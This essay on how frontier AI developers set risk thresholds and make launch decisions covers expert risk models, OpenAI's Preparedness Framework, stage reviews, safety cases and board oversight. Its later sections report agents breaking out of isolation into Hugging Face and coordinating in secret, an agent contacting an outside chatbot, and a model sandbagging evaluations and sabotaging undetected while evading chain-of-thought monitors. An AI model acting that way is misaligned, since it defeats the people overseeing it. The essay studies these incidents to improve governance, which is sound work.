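A developer cannot convene nine experts every time an engineer adjusts a filter. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), also led by SaferAI, proposes using the risk model once to set thresholds that staff can check day to day. The thresholds come in pairs. One is for a key risk indicator, which measures danger, such as a score on a hacking test. The other is for a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work, such as how many conversations a month get past them. Once the model reaches the danger threshold, the safeguards must meet theirs.

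In one fictional example, a developer whose model scores 60 per cent on Cybench must protect it from theft to a stated security level, to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent a year. If the developer cannot reach the required security level, it must pause development until it can.

Fixing any two of the limit on risk, the danger score and the quality of the safeguards determines the third. A company that has promised to keep the risk below 1 per cent and then trains a more capable model needs better safeguards, and it should be able to use the risk model to work out how much better. The resulting thresholds are similar to the capability thresholds that developers already use, except that an outsider can ask why the threshold is 60 per cent and get an answer in terms of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses the same pairs of indicators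 to assess developers' policies.

Campos and colleagues acknowledge that current methods make it hard to link scores to harm. They also expect that capability tests will eventually not be enough, because once a model is clearly able to cause a disaster, the developer needs evidence that it won't. In early 2025, no method could provide strong assurance of this for large language models.

### A worked example

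Suppose Larch has a second limit, for ransomware attacks on ports. Its new model may add at most $40 million a year to the expected damage. Criminals make 200 attempts a year, and each success causes $50 million of damage. To succeed, they have to break into the port's network, reach the computers that control the cranes, and lock those computers before anyone notices. Without AI, their chances of completing these steps are 20, 50 and 40 per cent, so 4 per cent of attempts succeed. That makes eight successful attacks and $400 million of damage a year.

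After testing the model, Larch's experts conclude that it would raise the chance of breaking in from 20 to 22.5 per cent and make no difference afterwards. The overall success rate goes up from 4 to 4.5 per cent. The added damage is:

200 attempts × 0.5 percentage points × $50 million = $50 million a year

This is over the limit, so Larch may not launch. Its engineers then build a filter that halves the model's effect. The added damage falls to $25 million, and the model passes.

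However, the experts were unsure about the 22.5 per cent and thought the chance of breaking in could be as high as 30 per cent. That would add 2 percentage points to the overall success rate instead of 0.5. The added damage would then be $200 million without the filter and $100 million with it, and the model would fail by a wide margin even though neither the test nor the filter had changed.

| Estimate used by the rule | Added success rate | Added damage without filter | Added damage with filter | Result with filter, at a $40 million limit |
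|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 0.5 points | $50 million | $25 million | Pass |
| Average, if the upper estimate has a one-in-ten chance of being right | 0.65 points | $65 million | $32.5 million | Pass |
| Upper estimate | 2 points | $200 million | $100 million | Fail |

Larch uses the same figures to set the threshold for the filter. The filter has to remove at least a fifth of the model's effect if the best guess is right, and four-fifths if the upper estimate is right.

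The example assumes that the number of attempts stays at 200. If the model attracted new criminals who made 20 more attempts a year, the added damage without the filter would be $95 million instead of $50 million. Murray and colleagues have experts estimate the number of attackers separately for this reason, but their method does not account for the chance that a higher success rate would attract more attackers.

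### What the rule has to settle beforehand

Larch's executives could get either answer by choosing an estimate after seeing the results, so the rule has to name the estimate in advance. Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of this work before the final training run, partly because an approaching release date pressures everyone to compromise.

"The expert estimate" is too vague a term, because the most likely value and the average can be far apart. With the filter on, the average for Larch stays within the limit until the upper estimate has more than a one-in-five chance of being right. In the real ransomware study, a few very high values pulled the experts' average above at least three-quarters of the simulated results. A rule based on a typical result could have led to the opposite decision from one based on the average.

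An upper estimate also needs a definition. It could be the highest figure that any expert gave, or the figure that 95 per cent of the simulated results fall below. Using an upper estimate will sometimes hold back a harmless model, but it gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests, since better evidence may lower the estimate. The developer gains much less from narrowing the range if only its best guess has to meet the limit.

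The rule should also deal with rare disasters separately. Expected damage of $25 million a year could mean one $50 million attack every other year, or a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $25 billion catastrophe. Few people would treat these as equally acceptable. Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount, and that their method probably handles extreme events badly. A developer could set one limit on average damage and another on the chance of a catastrophe.

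The result also depends on the safety margin. At an estimate of $25 million, the model passes if Larch's rule requires the estimate to be at least a quarter below the limit (a ceiling of $30 million), but fails if the rule requires it to be at least half below (a ceiling of $20 million). A company that already uses an upper estimate needs a smaller margin for testing errors, because otherwise it would count the same uncertainty twice, but it still needs a margin for later changes.

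Often the evidence will be inconclusive, so the rule has to specify who bears the burden of proof. With the filter on, Larch's estimates run from $25 million to $100 million, on both sides of the limit. Larch launches if the safety team has to prove that the model is too dangerous, but waits if the product team has to prove that it is safe enough. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, a developer treats a model as having crossed a threshold unless the evidence excludes it. A company that runs a poor test then faces the consequences itself, which seems right when other people would suffer the harm. But nobody can rule out everything, so the rule also has to specify how much evidence is enough, such as 95 per cent confidence that the added damage is below $40 million.

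Finally, the rule has to cover retesting. Campos and colleagues want developers to test at fixed intervals as well as after set increases in computing power, because new tools and ways of prompting can make a finished model more capable. Retesting after a failure is riskier. Suppose a test wrongly passes a dangerous model one time in five. A company that may try three times and keep the best result has a 49 per cent chance of getting that model passed. The rule should count every attempt, and let the count restart only after a recorded change to the model or its safeguards, or after someone has found a fault in the test.

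### How much a pass proves

A developer usually learns more from a failed test than from a passed one. If a model fails by breaking into a simulated network, the developer knows it can break into that network. If it doesn't break in, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have brought it out.

Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do. It includes giving the model suitable tools, trying different instructions and letting it work longer on each problem. Campos and colleagues say that testers should put in as much effort as attackers would, and that tests should aim for an upper bound on the model's abilities. They also want independent experts to vet the methods and run their own tests. If Larch's testers brought out only half of the model's effect on ports, the true increase would be 1 percentage point. The added damage with the filter would then be $50 million, so a model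 that passed at $25 million would be over the limit. A binding rule should therefore specify a minimum effort for elicitation, because otherwise the company could pass by testing badly.

Behavioural tests are also less reliable if a model can tell that it is being tested, because it might behave well during the test and differently afterwards, or hide an ability that would get it restricted. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous tendency, and a test catches nine out of ten of those while passing every safe model. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 1 per cent. Now suppose that dangerous models recognise the test half the time and behave well when they do. The test then catches only 45 per cent of them, and the chance that a model is dangerous after a pass rises to almost 6 per cent. The people deciding on the launch see the same result in both cases, but they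 should give it much less weight in the second.

Good scores on safety tests don't always predict what a model will do. In a recent case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York City Council on 5 October 2026 that these agents had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations", which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*). They had nonetheless coordinated in secret, and OpenAI took days to find out. This doesn't show that the agents had recognised the earlier tests, because those tests may not have covered that kind of behaviour.

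### The New York hearing

Kokotajlo was speaking at a hearing on a package of AI bills. The council had also summoned the developers. Its speaker, Julie Menin, asked them for what a risk model is supposed to provide. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Meta also sent a representative, but SpaceX's AI unit did not appear, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce its subpoena.

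Menin asked each company to quantify the risk of the worst catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she didn't know. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that she didn't think it mattered whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, since "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". She said developers should not train a model unless they could make an extremely strong case that they could keep it under human control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

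The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported the other companies' answers. Alice Friend of Google said the science was not yet rigorous enough to assign precise probabilities to certain catastrophic risks. Shane Cahill of Meta said he did not want to be imprecise. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said the company had worked for four years on quantifying risks, including biological and cyber risks. He called the process intricate but said Anthropic publishes reports on how likely it thinks certain threats are. Graham was the only one of the four to point to published estimates, but they cover particular threats, and Menin had asked about the worst case.

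Dwyer's answer is better than it sounds, because if 1 per cent is already far too much, nobody needs to know whether the true figure is 1 or 20 per cent to say no. She also put the burden of proof on the developer, as a "cannot rule out" rule does. But OpenAI trains and releases models, so it must believe that their risk is well below 1 per cent, and that belief is itself an estimate. It is hard to know whether a case for safety is "extremely strong" without some idea of how often similar cases would turn out to be wrong.

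Former employees of the companies were more willing to give figures. Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic, thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path. Gioino reports that Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Figures like these may be a good reason to slow down the whole field, but they are not enough to decide whether to release a particular model. That would require an estimate of how much the model adds to the risk.

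Menin also asked the companies, under oath, to commit not to release a model that had failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not chosen. According to ABC Color, Dwyer replied that OpenAI would not release models it did not consider safe. She said that outside parties and the American and British governments take part in its evaluations, and that the company had delayed launches to strengthen safeguards and would do so again if necessary. Graham called independent evaluations one of the most important parts of the process, and Cahill described a safety system with several layers.

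None of these answers is the commitment Menin asked for. A promise not to release models that OpenAI considers unsafe would still let it release a model that had failed a test, if it judged the model safe. Her question was also too broad for a sensible company to answer with a plain yes, because developers run many tests and failing a minor one should not stop a launch. But a company could have named the tests that a model must pass before launch, the pass marks, and the outside testers whose results it would accept.

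One bill before the council would require third-party validation of some AI systems before anyone deployed them in the city. Dwyer acknowledged that voluntary commitments and self-regulation are not enough to ensure safety, and said OpenAI supports regulation aimed at frontier models.

### Rough numbers or unstated judgement

Friend and Cahill were worried about false precision, and the cyber models show why. The $102 million figure depends on choices the researchers could reasonably have made differently, even though it looks like a measurement. One of their own calculations supported using 150 attempts per gang instead of 200, which would have lowered the figure to about $77 million. An executive who wanted to launch the AI model could look for choices that lower the estimate at every step. Anything a cyber model leaves out, such as a new kind of attack, also counts as zero, and people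 in a meeting may forget it was left out.

A developer that refuses to give a number still has to make the same assumptions. When it decides that a model offers no "significant" help to criminals, it is guessing how many criminals there are, what they can already do and how much damage they would cause. Outsiders can't examine those guesses, and the people inside may not realise that they disagree. Two experts who argue about whether a model is dangerous might find, once they write down their figures, that they disagree only about the number of criminals.

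Numerical predictions are also useful because they can be proved wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts ten times more damage and the crime statistics show no change, the developer knows to review the risk model. A prediction of "significantly" more damage is much harder to disprove. Rough figures can help with comparisons too. If two filters are tested against the same scenario, an error in the number of gangs affects both results equally, so the developer can still see which filter is better.

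The case for rough numbers is therefore stronger than the case for none, provided that the developer publishes the whole range and the reasons for it. The model passes if the whole range is below the limit and fails if the whole range is above it. If the limit falls inside the range, as it does for Larch, the decision has to depend on who bears the burden of proof.

This works best for cyberattacks, where criminals have left a long record. There is no comparable record of AI systems escaping human control, so a figure of 0.1 or 10 per cent would be mostly guesswork. A capability threshold is more practical there, with the burden of proof on the developer, though somebody still has to judge whether the developer has met that burden.

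## Who signs off on a release at the leading developers?

At OpenAI, an internal committee advises on whether a model is safe enough to release, and the chief executive decides. Most of the leading developers' published frameworks do not make clear who makes the final decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reported this in December 2025 after comparing twelve frameworks, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

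### From test to launch at OpenAI

OpenAI's rules are in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. They apply to every frontier model the company plans to release, and to a model already on sale if its conditions of use change enough, for example if OpenAI starts letting customers train it further on their own data.

The tests focus on three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI has two capability thresholds for each danger. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of danger, for example by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen.

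OpenAI first puts every model through a set of automated tests. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best tools available. OpenAI treats even this result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

OpenAI staff put the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study with human participants or a test by outside experts.

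The group considers the score chosen beforehand but also uses "holistic judgment" about all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were. If Larch used this procedure, a model that took over two of ten simulated networks might exceed the indicative score, and the committee could still decide that the networks were too easy to count. Some judgment is reasonable, but the score then only starts a discussion, which can include someone who wants the launch.

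If the model has reached the High level, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm once released, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and how much risk remains. OpenAI picks a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard. For a system that detects misuse, the measure might be the share of harmful requests it catches, or how long staff take to fix a newly discovered way around it.

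The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend the launch, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose other conditions, such as stronger filters or a smaller group of users. OpenAI tells the group to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the new version, describes the group's task as advising leadership on whether a model is safe enough to deploy.

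This test of adequacy replaced the 2023 rule that a model had to score "medium" or below with its safeguards on. OpenAI has dropped the "low" and "medium" levels and now calls rerunning the capability tests on a model with safeguards a "flawed approach". The criticism is fair, since a model may refuse every question in a test and still give in to a trick that the testers never tried. But the new rule requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the framework sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". Two careful committees could disagree about the same evidence, and a chief executive could overrule either of them without breaking any written limit.

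### The chief executive's decision

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes all the final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. As in 2023, leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and chair and can act without the group. Members serve one-year terms that leadership can renew, so a member who kept objecting to launches would need the people behind those launches to reappoint them. Unlike the head of safety at Larch, the group cannot hold up a launch by refusing to sign.

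OpenAI keeps a record of the reports that reach the group advising its leadership on releases, and of the group's decision and reasons. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive information. For major launches, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for going ahead, though it may redact this information. Its framework does not require it to tell the public when leadership has rejected the group's advice. Customers would probably never learn of an override, though an employee could notice one by comparing the recommendation in the summary with what OpenAI launched.

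| Question | Answer in the April 2025 framework |
|---|---|
| Who recommends? | The Safety Advisory Group, whose members leadership appoints |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Who can override? | Leadership can reject the group's advice, and the board can reverse leadership's decision |
| Does anyone record or publish an override? | OpenAI records the group's advice and reasons and publishes its own reasons for major launches, but has no duty to publish a disagreement |
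| Do the rules cover internal deployment? | Yes, for agents that substantially extend what AI can do, and for Critical models even during development |

OpenAI arranges independent tests when it judges that a launch warrants them and when good testers are available, and its Safety Advisory Group may ask outside experts for an independent opinion on the evidence. Outside experts could greatly improve the group's advice, but they don't make the final decision, and OpenAI can exclude them by deciding that a launch doesn't need them.

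This framework requires in advance that a High model have adequate safeguards, but the chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's commercial success, decides whether they are adequate. A test result is therefore not strictly binding. The strongest check on the chief executive's decision is the board's power to reverse it.

### Whether the 2025 framework still applies

OpenAI does not seem to have replaced the *Preparedness Framework*. In May 2026 it published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and said that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applied the *Preparedness Framework* to Astra, a model still in development. After a few days of test results and some expert assessments, the company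 concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it announced this the next day.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, described the model as the company's first at the Critical level for cyberattacks. In April 2025, OpenAI had expected a different order of events, in which it would update its framework before any of its models became that capable. For such a model, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a "Critical standard".

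The September overview lists many protections, including stricter isolation during development, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring of everything the model does and of its written reasoning. The framework sets a general standard for security at the High level, but the overview doesn't set one for Critical models, so readers can't check OpenAI's precautions against a standard. A rule that requires a developer to stop until it has written the next rule is an effective check on release only if outsiders can see the next rule.

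### Reviews before internal use and release

OpenAI's 2025 framework already required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself before staff used a model rated High for cyber capability on a large scale. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company changed its procedure for the period before release.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages. OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolation in the research stage, has employees use it for practical work in the internal stage, and releases it in the external stage. A model must pass a safety review to move to the next stage, and the reviewers assess both the model and its safeguards. A Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the checks at each stage.

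The danger increases considerably when a model moves from research to internal use, because the model gains access to the internet and to OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. If it behaves badly, it could interfere with the systems that OpenAI uses to build and run its models. OpenAI therefore tests the model's alignment before this stage, along with how easily people or other AI systems can monitor it. Some tests look for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of employees' work with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to see how the new model would have behaved.

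Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs more safety tests, attacks the model with automated tools, and publishes the results. The most capable models also go to outside testers. Staff review the alerts that the model set off during internal use and check whether its behaviour has changed. This part of the evidence for the release decision may be more realistic than a laboratory test, but to collect it OpenAI must first accept the risk of letting its own staff use the model.

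With Astra, OpenAI introduced a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". "Blocking" means that internal use has to wait for the evaluation, and the model stays in isolation until somebody clears it. An ordinary evaluation may still be running while employees are already using the model, so if the result is bad, somebody has to persuade them to stop. Blocking internal use improves on rules that apply only at release, because a model that deceives its developers can do damage before it reaches customers.

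The strictness of such a gate depends on the pass mark and on who can waive it, and the overview gives neither. It does report that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is good evidence of progress, but it doesn't show that Astra is safe enough, because half of Sol's rate could still be too high. According to 日本時事新聞, the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an unreleased research model of about the same size as Sol.

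Monitors rely heavily on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down while working on a task. In the same overview, OpenAI reports that Astra controls this text better than Sol and is less likely to write anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

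Even so, whoever signs off on a model like this should trust a clean result less. Under the 2025 framework, if a model underperforms on purpose, testers should either find a way to bring out its full ability or assume a cautious upper bound. The same caution would also make sense for a blocking evaluation.

It is less clear who carries out the stage reviews. OpenAI says that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a committee of the board. This leaves open whether the group sees every model before employees start using it. The group can only advise on whether to launch a model, but it has more authority over whether to make safety incidents public. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose an incident, and if staff disagree about whether to do so, the group decides, 日本時事新聞 reports.

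Someone also needs to be able to withdraw an approval. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. A monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating 3 minutes later, but stopping the job took about another two and a half hours. OpenAI has set up a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This removes most of the technical delay but doesn't shorten the time people take to decide, which could easily be the longer part.

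### How a safety case changes the burden of proof

OpenAI also wants the reviewers to start reading safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, while the debate about using them for frontier AI has only just begun.

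Under an ordinary capability threshold, the launch goes ahead unless a test reveals a problem. OpenAI's 2025 procedure follows this rule up to the High level. If a model stays below the indicative scores, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action. Above that level, the developer has to show that its safeguards are good enough. With a full safety case, the developer has the burden of proof from the start, and missing evidence is enough to stop the launch even if no test has failed.

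Safety cases for AI usually rely on three kinds of argument, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. An inability argument is that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. A control argument is that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model could do it. An alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to attempt it.

Suppose Larch has to write a safety case for its new model. The main claim is that the chance of someone using the model to close an emergency ward within a year is below 1 per cent. Larch can't argue that the model is incapable of this, because it took over two of ten simulated networks. Alignment doesn't help much, because the danger comes from criminals who give the model instructions. Larch therefore has to rely on control, by showing that its filters stop nearly all of these criminals. As evidence, it offers the results of 200 hours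 of attacks by hired experts.

A reviewer then notices that all the experts wrote in English. Under a plain threshold rule, perhaps nobody would have asked about other languages, because the filters had passed every test Larch ran. But the safety case makes a claim about criminals in general, and its evidence covers only those who write in English. The launch waits until Larch tests the filters in other languages or restricts the model to English-speaking customers, which would probably be hard to enforce.

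OpenAI wants developers to have to make such arguments well before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which the model improves by trial and error. The documents would cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

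Seven weeks later, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced, and said the stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Both statements can be true if the company has started writing safety cases that do not yet meet its intended standard. An early safety case can still be useful because a reviewer can reject a weak argument. But the new burden of proof falls on the engineers who write the case, and if leadership still decides whether they have met it, a chief executive in a hurry can accept a poor argument as easily as a poor test score.

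### The objection about unknown hazards

A safety case lists the ways something could go wrong and addresses each one, so it can't cover a danger nobody has thought of, such as a completely new method of attack. OpenAI's 2025 framework has this limit, since the company considers the risk low enough once it has dealt with "all plausible known vectors" of severe harm.

The Hugging Face incident shows how this can happen. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents from each other and from the internet, but the agents could reach an internal service that supplied software components. They wrote files to it as a way to exchange messages, and they also used it to get onto the internet. A safety case written in June would probably have cited the isolation as evidence that the agents could not communicate, and the reviewers might well have accepted it.

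Other developers have the same weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most of the twelve frameworks scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. They concentrated on a fixed list of risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and had no process for identifying others.

The objection is a good reason not to treat an accepted safety case as proof. A long, well-organised document can also make reviewers more confident than the evidence justifies. But the objection doesn't support going back to thresholds alone, because a threshold on a hacking test also misses any danger the test doesn't cover. A safety case at least states its assumptions in writing, so a reviewer can hire someone to try to disprove a claim such as "the agents cannot communicate".

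OpenAI now continuously tests how well its models are isolated by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape and contact agents they are supposed to be separated from. This can reveal unknown hazards before a real incident does. It works better for isolation, where a breach is easy to recognise, than for dangers that nobody has defined well enough to test.

Developers can also prefer safety arguments that don't depend on predicting the attack. A model with no network connection can't misuse the network in ways its developers didn't foresee, whereas a filter has to recognise each kind of misuse. OpenAI took this approach when it decided to train frontier models without live internet access. Developers can't use it for a public release, because customers need to reach the model.

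### How the twelve frameworks scored

The December 2025 study gives the broadest comparison of what developers have promised about these decisions. SaferAI, which also did the risk-modelling work on ransomware, rated twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria from Campos and colleagues' risk management framework. For each company and criterion, the researchers gave a score, the supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

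Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 per cent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, had the lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 per cent, which the researchers call the "peer ceiling".

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
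| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |

Governance, which includes who decides and who checks the decision, has the highest ceiling and the widest gap. The researchers suggest this may be because companies can borrow governance from other industries, while some methods of analysing AI risk don't exist yet.

One criterion in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* was whether a company has an executive in charge of risk, as banks do. The median score was zero. Anthropic scored 75 per cent and was the only company to describe such a position in detail. It calls this person the Responsible Scaling Officer, and under its 2023 policy the job included the quarterly reports to the board. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, scored 25 per cent each for mentioning a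 related role without describing it properly. The researchers credited none of the others, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, with such a position.

One advantage of a named officer over a committee like OpenAI's is that everyone knows whose job it was to object when a launch goes wrong. But you can't tell from the title how much power the officer has. An officer who can refuse to sign can block the release, while one who only reports to the board depends on the directors to act.

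The frameworks were also vague about go/no-go rules. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, so an outsider can't predict what a company will do after a failed test or show afterwards that it broke a promise. The researchers accept that this freedom may be practical while the science is uncertain. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who could at least check whether the company had followed its own procedure. Some companies had also weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

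These scores need some caution because they depend on the standard SaferAI used, and its own researchers had led the development of that standard. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

The study's main limitation is that it rates what companies write in their frameworks, not what they do. A company could score well for having a risk officer whom the chief executive always ignores, yet get no credit for a head of safety who regularly stops launches if its framework didn't mention the practice. The ratings also predate OpenAI's stage reviews and blocking evaluation, so they can't show whether those have made a difference.

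The low scores for governance are still hard to excuse. A company can reasonably leave out a risk estimate that nobody yet knows how to make, but it already knows who makes its launch decisions. It could name that person, state who may overrule them, and promise to publish every override.

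## What power does the board have over a launch?

OpenAI's chief executive decides on releases, but the board of directors can reverse the decision. Most boards could do the same. Under Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, the board manages a company or directs the people who manage it, so directors could in principle decide on every launch themselves. In practice, they leave launches to executives and keep a few powers in reserve.

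### What directors can do about a release

Directors can approve the limits on risk, as Larch's board did on 3 March when it accepted a 1 per cent chance of an emergency ward closing. The limit constrains executives even if the board never hears about a particular model, because they can't launch one with a 3 per cent chance without asking the board for a higher limit. Directors can also demand reports. These can't stop a launch, but without them the board has little reason to use its other powers.

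A veto does nothing unless the directors use it, so a rule that Larch can't launch without the board's written approval is stronger. Under that rule, the model stays unreleased if the directors haven't read their papers, and the product team has a good reason to answer their questions quickly. The board can also delay a launch until engineers have fixed a specific problem. Directors probably find this easier than a veto, since they don't have to declare the product a failure.

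A board's most drastic power is to replace the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned in less than a week (Courthouse News, *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*). A board is unlikely to go that far over one doubtful test result, and OpenAI's directors now know that a dismissal may be reversed.

### What directors need

Suppose Larch's testers finish on a Thursday, the directors receive an eighty-page report on Friday, and the launch is on Monday. The report puts the risk at 0.6 per cent and leaves out that one expert thought it could be 2.5 per cent. Part-time directors will probably not discover the omission over a weekend, but an analyst who worked for the board and had watched the tests might. If the analyst reported to the head of product instead, they would have a reason to keep quiet.

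OpenAI's earlier board had doubts of this kind. "We did not have a high degree of confidence that we were informed," former director Tasha McCauley said in video testimony, according to Courthouse News. She was testifying in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against the company over its turn to profit. The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and Musk said he would appeal, KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports. The trial put several directors' accounts of the board's work on the public record.

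Directors also need to have little to gain from the launch. A director who owns shares bears part of the cost of a delay, while most of the benefit goes to strangers, such as the patients in Larch's hospitals. Companies usually call directors independent if they don't work for management, but an outside director can still own many shares or run a firm that depends on the company's products.

### The duty to oversee

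Delaware law gives directors a personal reason to ask for reports. In *In re Caremark* (1996), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them important information. The state's Supreme Court confirmed this in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and said that directors breach the duty if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. A shareholder who sues must show bad faith, not just carelessness.

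Such claims usually fail, but courts have been more willing to let them proceed when the danger is central to the business. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received worrying reports about hygiene. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it, and nothing in its minutes showed that the reports had reached the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead. Two years later, the Court of Chancery allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors after two of the company's aircraft crashed.

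An AI developer whose board received no regular reports on dangerous capabilities would look a lot like Blue Bell. The duty constrains directors much less once they receive those reports. Directors who read that a model carries serious risks, discuss them honestly and approve the launch are fairly safe from liability, because courts rarely second-guess an honest business decision. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's mortgage losses, the Court of Chancery distinguished between failing to prevent lawbreaking and misjudging a business risk, and it dismissed the claims that the directors should have foreseen the losses. A court could easily treat the release of a dangerous model as a business risk if it broke no law.

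California's Senate Bill 53 may make it easier for shareholders to win a *Caremark* claim against a board, because it requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. A board that knew its company was ignoring its framework would be tolerating a breach of the law, which is closer to the cases that shareholders have won. But shareholders bring *Caremark* claims on the company's behalf, so any money goes to the company. Someone injured by the model would need a different kind of lawsuit.

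### What public benefit status changes

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a legal form for companies that pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Their directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's charter, as listed on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic's charter names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

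Public benefit corporation law mainly protects directors who want to be cautious. If an ordinary company's board gave up $50 million in sales to protect hospitals, a shareholder might complain that the directors had wasted the company's money. Larch's board could answer that the law required them, as directors of a public benefit corporation, to consider patients. The law doesn't require them to put patients first, so a board that weighed both sides and launched would normally have met its duty too. Only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce that duty.

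### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee for these decisions. It took its present form in September 2024, when it replaced a committee that included Altman and could only make recommendations. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*, the new committee would oversee safety evaluations for major releases and could delay a release until its concerns were adequately addressed. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members in 2024 were Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

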